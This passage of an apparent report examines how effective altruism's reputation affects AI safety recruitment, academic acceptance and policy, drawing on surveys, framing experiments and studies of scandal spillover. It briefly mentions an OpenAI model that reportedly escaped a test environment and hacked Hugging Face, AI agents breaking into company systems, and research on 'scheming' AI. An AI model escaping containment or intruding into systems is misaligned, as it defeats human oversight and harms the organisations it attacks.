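2. People who believe this have ordinary reasons to act, since they and everyone they love could die. They don't need a theory about future generations.
3. Some able people dislike the way effective altruism and longtermism present the problem, finding it too utilitarian, too philosophical or too remote.
4. Recruiters overrate this presentation because it worked on them, and because their friends and their standing are in the movement.

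She concluded that recruiters should shift a moderate share of their effort to direct appeals about existential risk for a few years, and she wanted to keep recruitment through effective altruism strong.

The argument depends on the danger being near. If advanced AI were a century away, only people who cared about later generations would have much reason to give up a career for it. Zabel accepts that her case would have looked much weaker in 2012, before the advances in AI and the pandemic, which showed how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster.

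Vanessa, who replied to Zabel, has made AI risk her life's mission for ordinary reasons. She wrote that she is not a longtermist and cares far more about herself and those around her than about strangers. She would also hire people who work on the problem only because they find the mathematics interesting. But Zabel admitted that she knew relatively few people whom existential risk alone had drawn into full-time work on AI or biological risks, though this was less true by 2023. Another commenter, NickLaing, doubted that such people would stay. He thought many would agree with a warning about extinction, but few would devote their lives to the problem without a deeper philosophy.

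Zabel had only "hints" that the movement's way of presenting things was putting people off. The surveys can't show whether it was, because they cover people who joined. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which is based on interviews with people in the field, gives some support. Common answers about the field's mistakes included being too insular and alienating people by expressing weird or extreme views. But many people also find the idea of AI killing everyone weird, and those put off by it would not like it any better without the movement's philosophy.

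Arepo, another commenter, pointed out that someone who joins AI safety to avoid dying should care nearly as much about a nuclear war that kills 90 per cent of people as about extinction. The organisations doing the recruiting, however, often focus on AI and the worst pandemics because those might end humanity, and that choice depends on valuing the distant future. So longtermism may be unnecessary for persuading people to work on AI safety but still matter for deciding which disasters to prioritise.

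*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* reaches a similar conclusion to Zabel's, arguing that most high-priority work doesn't need longtermism to justify it. By October 2023, when Open Philanthropy held its *AMA* about hiring, Zabel's team had acted on the idea by changing its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "GCR Capacity Building", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risks. The new name came after the FTX scandal, but Zabel's reasoning came before it, so the change is poor evidence that the scandal drove the funder away from the label.

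### What recruits for one cause may lack

The main objection to Zabel is that people who join AI safety because AI frightens them have less reason to change causes when priorities shift than effective altruists who chose AI because it seemed the best way to help. Jelle Donders argued in reply to Zabel that people who look for the most important problem will take existential risk seriously while it is the most important, but people who start with existential risk won't necessarily look for anything else. He also feared that a community with one cause would have fewer people to challenge its assumptions and could become dogmatic.

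OllieBase, another commenter, similarly argued that the movement might have taken much longer to recognise the risks from AI if, in the early 2010s, it had settled on telling people that some charities are extremely effective and stopped teaching the reasoning behind that claim. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, accepted that talking about catastrophic risks might bring in more resources than talking about longtermism, but mildly opposed the switch because he expected it to harm the community's reasoning.

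Zabel gave an example that supports her critics. The wellbeing of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two aims might conflict. A recruit who joined to protect their family would have little reason to give any weight to the wellbeing of digital minds. Zabel thought this problem was worth watching, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching more people.

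The critics' evidence is no better than hers. One essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled meeting several impressive people who had finished BlueDot's course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. That is a bad sign for a course meant to staff the field, but it is one person's memory. None of the critics compared recruits who came through effective altruism with those who did not, to see who changed their minds more readily. People who came through effective altruism also settle into careers, acquire specialised skills and stop looking at alternatives.

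How much the objection matters depends on the job. An engineer can be very good at testing whether models deceive their users without having compared AI with malaria as a cause. The habit of comparing causes matters much more for someone who allocates $150 million in grants, or who runs an organisation that may have to change direction. The movement could supply a small share of the field's recruits and still be useful if those recruits ended up in such posts. Critics could then fairly complain that people from one small movement were steering a field whose other members had never heard of it.

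### Dropping the name

Organisations recruit without the effective altruism label, and the surveys of members showed that individuals dropped it too. On the movement's forum, one member blamed a kind of trauma. He argued that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 became "EA-adjacent" afterwards because the collapse had shattered something central to their lives. In his view, they then assumed that everyone else was also thinking about the collapse, when outsiders barely knew the movement existed.

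The polls support him about outsiders, but his explanation covers only some of the people who left the label behind. Readers offered several other reasons:

- One had stopped promoting the movement before FTX failed, after raising concerns about racism with CEA staff and other prominent members and finding their response weak.
- Others agreed with the principles but disliked the culture, or thought that outsiders would confuse them with a faction they disagreed with.
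- A British reader recalled that many people working on the movement's causes had avoided the label before 2020, partly because they saw effective altruism as a question and not an identity.
- Another suspected that people closer to political power simply had more to lose by being frank.

One reader admitted to not knowing which reasons were their own. People could easily mistake worry about their status and future jobs for a strategic choice to make AI safety more persuasive, which is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks them why they dropped the name "effective altruism".

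Anthropic's leaders are the most prominent case. They include Dario Amodei, who disclaims the label, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, who is married to Karnofsky. The member who wrote about trauma complained that Daniela and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had answered questions about the movement as though they hardly knew it, but he allowed that the press might have quoted them unfairly. One reader thought that Askell's single quoted sentence was ambiguous, and noted that she displays her Giving What We Can pledge on her own website, which would be odd if she were hiding a connection. Another pointed out that Anthropic's staff have a substantive disagreement with the many effective altruists who doubt that anybody should be trying to build such powerful AI. Staff could therefore know the movement well, share much of its history and still truthfully say that they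 don't belong to it.

Distancing AI safety programmes from the effective altruism label has some benefits. Students can join a reading group without first forming an opinion about Bankman-Fried, and researchers such as Vanessa can work with effective altruists without accepting their moral philosophy. The size of the benefit is uncertain because programmes without the label grew at the same time as the AI boom.

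Playing down a person's or organisation's ties to effective altruism causes problems when somebody reports them. These ties are easy to find in grant databases, old forum posts and conference programmes, and a reporter who asks about them usually knows the answer already. An evasive reply makes an ordinary connection look like a secret, and critics in Washington later presented such connections that way. Evasive replies also cast doubt on colleagues who never hid anything.

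Most of that harm comes from denying a connection, not from failing to advertise it. The member who complained about Anthropic suggested that its leaders could say that they had been involved in effective altruism for years, still sympathised with its core ideas and saw the company's work as separate. Kairos, which recruits students for AI safety, already does something similar. It stated in its launch announcement that one of its two founding programmes came from CEA.

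## Experiments on labels and messengers, and studies of other scandals

A randomised experiment can show how many people the name "effective altruism" puts off, which enrolment figures can't. If researchers show everyone the same description and randomly choose who also sees the name, a clear difference between the two groups' reactions must come from the name.

### Names and descriptions

Rethink Priorities, a pollster in effective altruism's own network, ran three pilot studies of how the public reacts to the movement's vocabulary. Donors on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, paid for the work first, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, then added $88,240. The evidence on the movement's name therefore comes from organizations with ties to the movement.

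In the most useful of the studies, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults to rate ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". It randomly assigned 690 of them to see only names, 696 only short descriptions, and 710 both. Most names did worse alone than the descriptions did, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably not knowing what a phrase like "existential security" meant. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving", which are easier to understand, did well without a description. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and respondents chose it most often as the idea they liked least.

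The comparison that matters for reputation is between people who read a description of effective altruism and people who read the same description under its name. Rethink Priorities describes no penalty for adding the name, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. People who read descriptions rated only five ideas each, so probably only a few hundred in each group rated effective altruism. With 300 in each, the smallest difference that the experiment would detect four times out of five is:

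2.8 × √(2 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

A bigger limitation is that few Americans know the movement. Nearly everyone in the experiment was reacting to an unfamiliar phrase, so the result suggests that the name "effective altruism" doesn't put off people who are new to it. The experiment doesn't show whether the name repels people who associate it with a fraud.

Another of the studies asked about 1,200 British adults to rate several ideas, each with its name and a description. AI safety came out on top:

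| Idea | Average rating out of 7 | Chance that a person likes AI safety more |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. A 61 per cent chance corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and the 78 per cent chance for longtermism corresponds to about 1.1. Longtermism's poor result supports Zabel's advice to recruit people for AI safety without longtermism, at least when the audience is the general public. Longtermism may have done poorly partly because its description was abstract and mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away.

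The British results are poor evidence about how much the effective altruism label would harm an AI safety group. Respondents rated different ideas rather than the same idea under different names, and someone can like AI safety more than effective altruism without objecting to effective altruists working on it. Each respondent also rated every idea, which encourages comparison. A member of the research team said that to learn how many people each name would attract, researchers would show each person only one name and ask whether they wanted to get involved.

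Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, were also bad at guessing these results, and got four of Rethink Priorities' six questions wrong. In two of those four, they overrated the appeal of the movement's own names, which is the mistake Zabel accused recruiters of making. They gave a 67 per cent chance that Britons would prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and a 72 per cent chance that Britons would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

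### Who gives the warning

No known experiment keeps a warning about AI the same and varies whether the person giving it belongs to the effective altruism movement. This would be the most useful experiment, but running it on the general public would not help much. If one person in fifty knows of the movement, and a speaker's membership lowers those people's trust by a full standard deviation, average trust would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would require about 39,000 people in each group (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.02)²). If everyone in the sample already knew of the movement, about 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. But the most relevant people to test are officials, journalists and AI researchers, and it would be hard to persuade 800 of them to take part.

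Critics of the movement often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two used American participants, and the third split its sample between Britain and the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

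The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the last. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). But in the last and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

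This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers less worried about other problems. It is weaker evidence about grants or the time of researchers and ministers, where giving more to one risk can easily leave less for another.

Extinction may still be a poor subject for winning active support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about it have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Dial tests, in which focus groups continuously register their approval as they listen, gave similar results. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, recommends starting with present problems such as harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped a test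 environment and hacked Hugging Face, and only then discussing catastrophe. The firm says this order worked with men and women, conservatives and liberals. Focus groups are small, and these were not randomly assigned to different messages, so the finding is suggestive at best.

Rethink Priorities also tested gentler and more provocative wording for eight causes on about 1,400 Americans. For AI, the gentle version referred to making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, while the provocative one mentioned human extinction. Provocative wording generally lowered ratings, with large drops for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. It made no visible difference for pandemics or climate change, and Rethink Priorities puts AI in neither group.

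### Unpopular allies

An AI safety group can choose its words well and still have allies whom its audience dislikes. Research on protest movements predicts that people may either think worse of the moderate group because of its allies or find it more reasonable by comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found in both of their experiments that a radical group increased support for a moderate one in the same movement. Participants read about a group whose aims and methods were randomly described as moderate or radical, and then about another group that was always moderate. In the animal rights experiment, with 1,116 participants, the radical methods included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with animals' blood. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, they included damaging fuel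 companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

Support for the moderate animal rights group averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about radical methods and 5.01 among people who had read about peaceful ones. For the moderate climate group, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. People who had read about radical methods also identified more with the moderate group, and the results did not depend on political party.

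Radical aims greatly reduced support for the group that held them but had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group. Support for the animal rights group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animal products. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. If the same is true in AI safety, longtermists' stranger ideas about the far future would do little harm to an AI safety group with more ordinary ones, and illegal or violent conduct by the group's allies would do more.

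The experiments made the two groups easy to tell apart. The groups had different names and no stated connection, and participants read about them within minutes of each other, which encourages comparison. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who persuade the public that two groups are one could weaken the benefit or turn it into harm. They also expect a moderate group to gain more if it openly distances itself from the radicals. Effective altruism and AI safety share staff, history and a major funder, which an opponent could cite to present them as one group.

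*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) studied how extreme protest affects the movement that uses it. In all six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. They saw the protests as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. Prior views on the issue made little difference.

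Simpson and colleagues found no such damage to the wider cause. Participants who had read about stone-throwing were as willing as others to support climate policies, possibly because they had also read about a respectable group with similar concerns and could reject the stone-throwers without rejecting the cause. AI safety has many such groups, including university laboratories and company research teams with no role in FTX. But these experiments are about protesters who break rules openly for the sake of their cause. Bankman-Fried stole from customers in secret, which gave people reason to doubt his sincerity and the judgement of those who had praised him. Research on scandals is therefore closer to his case.

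### Innocent firms, and charities

The clearest case of spillover involves the Swedish insurance company Skandia. In 2002 and 2003 it went through several scandals, over the sale of a subsidiary, its managers' pay and cheap flats for their relatives. Skandia also owned a mutual fund company that had done nothing wrong. Stefan Jonsson, Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Henrich Greve studied the fund company's customers in *Undeserved Loss* (2009).

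Customers withdrew money from the innocent fund company, and withdrew more with each press mention of the scandal, as Greve explained in INSEAD Knowledge. They also withdrew money from fund companies owned by other, equally innocent insurers, and from ones whose owners resembled Skandia in some way. Skandia took three years to recover. Greve says press mentions could have had this effect by telling more people about the scandal or by making people who already knew lose patience.

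The customers do not seem to have been protecting themselves from bad managers. Another INSEAD Knowledge article on the research reports no evidence that the funds with large withdrawals earned lower returns afterwards. Some investors who left when coverage was most negative may have missed unusually good returns.

People react more negatively to an ethical transgression by a non-profit than by a business, according to research by Matthew Hornsey, Cassandra Chapman and colleagues, summarised by UQ Business School (2020). Non-profits build public trust by doing good, and people are more disappointed when they betray it. Bankman-Fried ran a business in the name of charity, so his fraud may have provoked some of this disappointment. An AI safety group that asks for trust because it protects the public should expect a harsh reaction to a scandal of its own.

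Donors and workers may react differently to a scandal. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, describes a study of volunteers in which the severity of a charity's scandal affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their volunteering. A similar pattern would help explain why EA Funds lost donors after FTX failed while the AI safety workforce kept growing, though the boom in AI is a simpler explanation. ERNOP also says that researchers have studied volunteers much less than donors.

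The best-known charity scandal of recent years, over sexual misconduct by Oxfam staff in Haiti, became public in 2018. To tell whether its effects spilled over, one would need to know whether people also stopped giving to other aid charities, since Oxfam's own losses would not be evidence of spillover. One would also need to compare charities that resembled Oxfam with those that did not.

### When a scandal would reach AI safety groups

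Of the conditions under which a scandal harms other organizations, resemblance to the offender has the best evidence. Skandia's customers seem to have sorted fund companies by type of owner, and punished companies whose only link to the offender was having the same type of owner. To anyone who knows effective altruism, an AI safety group resembles the movement if it began as part of an effective altruism group, recruits from the same universities and talks about existential risk. A safety team at a machine-learning company resembles it much less. Most students who come across an online AI safety course don't know the movement, so they have nothing to compare the course with.

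A shared name makes the connection obvious even to people who know little, as it did for Skandia's fund company. Most AI safety programmes avoid that problem because they don't have "effective altruism" in their names. But the other insurers' fund companies still lost money, even though they didn't share Skandia's name. Leaving out the name is therefore only partial protection, and it works best with people who will never look further.

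Nobody appears to have measured how sharing a funder affects a group's reputation. The nearest evidence is again Skandia, where the link was ownership. A grant gives a funder less control than ownership does, but Coefficient Giving supports so much of AI safety that a reporter or congressional aide who checks a group's finances will often find its money there. Such a group's link to FTX is indirect. Bankman-Fried gave to the movement, and the group received money from the movement's largest remaining funder, which had no part in his fraud. A fair-minded reader would see that this is little evidence about the group's honesty, but Skandia's customers did not judge that carefully.

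Publicity prolongs spillover, and by 2025 Americans' recognition of Bankman-Fried's name had begun to fall. Skandia's recovery took three years. The same period after FTX's collapse would end in November 2025, and CEA's programmes did return to growth that year. But one insurance company's case can't establish how long the effects of scandals last, and a new controversy about the same people gives the press a reason to bring up the old one.

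A clear break should help a group most when the break is real. Most AI safety groups can truthfully say that they had nothing to do with running FTX, and those that received its money can say what they did with it. A break with effective altruism is less credible if the group still shares the movement's funder and founders. Simpson and colleagues advise moderates to emphasise differences in conduct, which outsiders can check more easily than differences in philosophy. For an AI safety group, this could mean publishing its accounts, conflicts of interest and technical results.

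Spillover is also weaker when people have other information to judge by. In Rethink Priorities' American experiment, one sentence of explanation moved many people from neutral to positive about ideas they had never heard of. People who already connect effective altruism with FTX would presumably need more explanation. AI safety groups have an advantage that effective altruism lacks, because people can now also judge them in light of a steady stream of news about AI. Someone who has just read about AI agents breaking into another company's systems can decide that safety research is worthwhile without having an opinion of the movement that once paid for much of it.

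It is uncertain how far these findings apply to officials. A customer can easily move money to another fund, and a donor can choose another charity. An official who needs advice on testing dangerous AI models has fewer alternatives and may keep meeting a group despite its connections. But officials also answer to politicians, voters and the press, so one who thinks a group is honest may still avoid it because an opponent could make the meeting look bad. That motive, which neither the Skandia study nor the experiments measured, could make spillover worse among officials than among customers.

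Reputation should matter less to AI researchers, who can judge a paper on its merits, but it may still affect them. Skandia's investors could look up their funds' returns, and many left anyway. Researchers also choose colleagues, employers and topics, often long before there are results to judge. Another weakness of the experiments, for both groups, is that they measured what strangers said in an online survey a few minutes after reading something, with nothing at stake. They are more reliable about the direction of an effect than its size, and the direction depends on whether people see two separate groups or one.

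## Effective altruism's image among AI researchers and scholars

Scholars who criticise effective altruism's role in AI safety object to the movement's philosophy, its money and its closed social world. They seldom base their case on FTX, and most of their objections would still apply if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Many of these critics work in the related field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software, so they are part of the academic community that AI safety advocates had to persuade.

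Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, focused her criticism on effective altruism's funding. In a Wired essay in late 2022, weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, she argued that the movement's donors were promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety, which helped companies build larger models and neglected the people AI was already harming. The funding ties are hard to dispute, since Tuna and Moskovitz gave to OpenAI's non-profit and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

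The claim that funding AI safety leads to neglect of AI ethics is weaker. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls it the distraction argument. It holds only if the two fields draw on the same money, talent and attention, and *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists that among the points the two sides dispute. A donor who gives to reduce the risk of extinction would probably not have funded research on hiring software instead.

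### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Émile Torres widened the charge in a 2024 paper for the journal First Monday. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four involve hopes of enhancing human beings, settling space or creating superhuman minds. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres review two waves of eugenics and argue that the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence descend from them. They also tabulate which people had ties to which movements. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the same thesis in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

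Many of those ties are real, but having members in common doesn't show that the movements have the same aims. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of the sick and hungry. Brennan grants that the concept explains something, because both men assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their disagreement baffling.

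Torres, a leading critic of the TESCREAL bundle, also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On the most important policy question, that position is closer to Yudkowsky's than Andreessen's is, although Yudkowsky and Andreessen both belong to the bundle. Membership is therefore a poor predictor of what someone wants done about AI.

Gebru and Torres can answer that they were tracing an ideology, not describing every adherent. Globaia notes in its simplified guide to the paper that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know of the connection. This defends the paper's history of the ideology but makes it much less useful as a criticism of individual researchers. For example, the quality of an engineer's test for whether a model lies to its users doesn't depend on where the concern about lying came from.

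Torres is often less careful than this. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (September 2026), Torres called the movement "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", although the company's chief executive says he is not an effective altruist.

### Was AI risk kept for insiders?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, claims in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that the movement talked to newcomers about global poverty and to committed members about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman argues that phrases such as "doing good" covered both, so the credibility the movement earned from malaria nets could draw recruits towards AI and existential risk.

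She read the movement's online spaces for four years without taking part, collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the movement's main forum. She also traced funding and used web archives to recover deleted pages. She chose not to interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile commentary on her dissertation by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, collects damaging quotations. In 2011 an influential member told a school student that the movement's careers service was right to talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who joined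 in 2016, later said that, with some exaggeration, the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Brennan, who defends the movement against Torres, complained in 2017 that people who donated only to Yudkowsky's institute filled their introductions with poverty examples.

Gleiberman's sources also contain the best evidence against concealment. In 2012 MacAskill wrote on a public forum that new members tend to start with poverty or animals and are often then convinced by arguments about existential risk. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, and AI has topped 80,000 Hours' published list of problems since that year. In 2019 and 2020 MacAskill and Todd complained publicly that people wrongly thought the movement was only about giving to the poor. Gleiberman's own phrase is "hidden in plain sight", and an organisation with a secret purpose would be unlikely to publish it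 and then correct people who had missed it.

These documents show that the leaders' interest in AI was not secret, but the emphasis of introductory material could still have been misleading. A student who picked up a leaflet about malaria in 2013 would not have searched old threads on a utilitarian forum. Settling the question would require a year-by-year comparison of AI's prominence in introductory material and in the leaders' own priorities. The quotations suggest a considerable gap in the early 2010s, which some organisers later tried to close. A 2019 guide warned that mentioning only uncontroversial causes could feel like a "bait and switch", and advised members to name a wide range of causes.

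Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead people, which goes well beyond what her quotations show. Yudkowsky and Alexander, whom she quotes at length, did not found CEA, and MacAskill was describing how people changed their minds. Global health also received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, which makes it unlikely to have been a disguise.

CEA has been less open about other things. In October 2022 Gleiberman asked it to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. CEA asked why she wanted to know, then stopped replying. She got the title deeds from the land registry instead.

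### How a field decides what it knows

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety as a culture. They looked at web forums, prize competitions and other such venues, and concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that this culture combines moral convictions with claims about AI, so outsiders need to understand it to evaluate the claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that close networks, common jargon and heavy reliance on trust could produce a monoculture in which nobody challenges shared mistakes.

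Ahmed and her colleagues chose places where the movement's influence was likely to be strong, and they might have found much less of it among a company's security engineers. A close-knit group can also be right. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, half a century before effective altruism had a name. ANU RegNet's talk description, *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, even uses the idea of an epistemic community to help officials decide when to defer to researchers worried about superintelligence.

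Whether to defer to researchers depends on whether outsiders can check their work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials, let others verify their results and disclose their attempts to make systems misbehave. These practices would answer Ahmed's criticism better than denying that the community exists. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, cites Ahmed's study, so the criticism is still current.

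### "Safety" against "ethics"

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed it, but researchers who studied AI's existing harms criticized it for dwelling on speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues describe the caricatures that came out of such disputes. In these caricatures, "ethics" people care about present injustice and dismiss powerful AI as hype, while "safety" people care about extinction, treat it as a technical problem and are motivated by effective altruism.

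Bristow and colleagues argue that the usual vocabulary is unfair to both groups. "Short term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, though discrimination will last a long time. "Long term" flatters people who worry about losing control of AI, though that could do serious harm within a decade. Using "ethics" for only one side ignores that longtermism is itself an ethical view. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased police software doesn't threaten the safety of the people it is used on.

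In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition that would remove the division by counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety. They find this definition simple and appealing, but at odds with how people in the field talk about their work.

Effective altruism's reputation probably made the dispute worse, because researchers who disliked the movement could dismiss AI safety as its project without considering the problem. But the two sides would disagree anyway. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to a factual disagreement over whether anyone could build AI that escapes human control in the foreseeable future. They also find a difference in values, as one side tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other prioritizes those who are worst off now. *Measuring the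 Machine* (2026) also calls money and competition alone too simple an explanation for the division.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics overlaps more than the public arguments suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from AI's capabilities. Researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

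*Mind the Gap!* reports a sharper separation. Using papers from twelve conferences, it found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 per cent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. It is odd for the overall figure to be higher than both, but the three numbers fit together if the count leaves out everyone who had published on both sides. For each collaboration between the camps, there would then be 2.77 within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318):

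(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

Leaving out the "mixed" authors would exclude 51 per cent of the authors in the network. The remaining authors, the specialists, do collaborate within their own camp more than chance would predict, since random pairing would have kept about half of their collaborations there. But most researchers with at least two papers in the sample were not specialists. The 51 per cent figure errs on the high side, because the study sorted papers by keywords, and one stray term from the other field's list was enough to classify an author as "mixed".

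### Did the association slow acceptance?

AI safety was marginal in academic computer science before FTX failed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identified no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) found that the field had regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no independent conference.

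Publications then grew quickly. The counts in *Mind the Gap!* combine safety and ethics papers:

| Year | Safety and ethics papers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | – |
| 2021 | 667 | +31% |
| 2022 | 938 | +41% |
| 2023 | 1,181 | +26% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | +58% |

Growth slowed in 2023, but this is poor evidence of damage from FTX's collapse. Researchers had written some of that year's papers before the collapse, and there was no obvious reason for it to reduce the number of ethics papers. The conferences may also have accepted more papers on every subject. The table shows that the two fields' combined output did not fall sharply, but safety output may still have grown more slowly.

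As of March 2026, AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. They had to collect 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers from the output of selected laboratories and individuals. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic AI safety researchers why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The field's separation from academia was therefore partly its own choice, though hostile reviewers could also have contributed. A newer venue that serves both camps, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was held for the second time in 2026.

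Academics' accounts of their own attitudes are the most direct evidence that the association once did harm. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment research and its community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened the feeling to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, but the article criticises the network Coefficient Giving funds, so Transformer is unlikely to have exaggerated the distrust to please its funder.

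Two accounts are too few to represent a discipline, and these are as much about the strangeness of the ideas as about the movement. They suggest that the association with effective altruism harmed AI safety most in the years before FTX collapsed, when there were few capable systems to study and academics had to judge the subject largely by the people promoting it. More capable AI has since given researchers their own reasons to take the subject seriously.

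Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts from many countries, whose second edition appeared in 2026. Neither man owes his reputation to effective altruism, so their support let other researchers accept the warning without endorsing the movement, though it is weak evidence of what the average researcher believes.

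Researchers who accept the ideas do not necessarily accept the community. Krueger wrote in 2023 that unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong led some established academics to think its users were very confident and knew very little. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, ignore the existing literature and rediscover old methods. Another group compared studies of "scheming" AI, which secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of the 1970s, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. The group took the danger seriously but worried that a small set of like-minded authors had written most of the papers.

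These complaints concern how people do research, and none of them depends on Bankman-Fried. Researchers could partly address them by citing earlier work and submitting their own to reviewers who don't already know them, but a new name or a better press office would not help. A survey of the movement's image among AI researchers would need separate questions about the risk from AI, the quality of the research and the people doing it, because someone can think AI could kill everyone and still distrust the group best known for warning about it.

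## The effective altruist label in AI policy disputes, 2023 to August 2026

Effective altruism became a political issue in Washington in October 2023, while Congress was deciding whether to regulate AI. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had launched with a grant of nearly $3 million. Later critics drew much of their material from the article.

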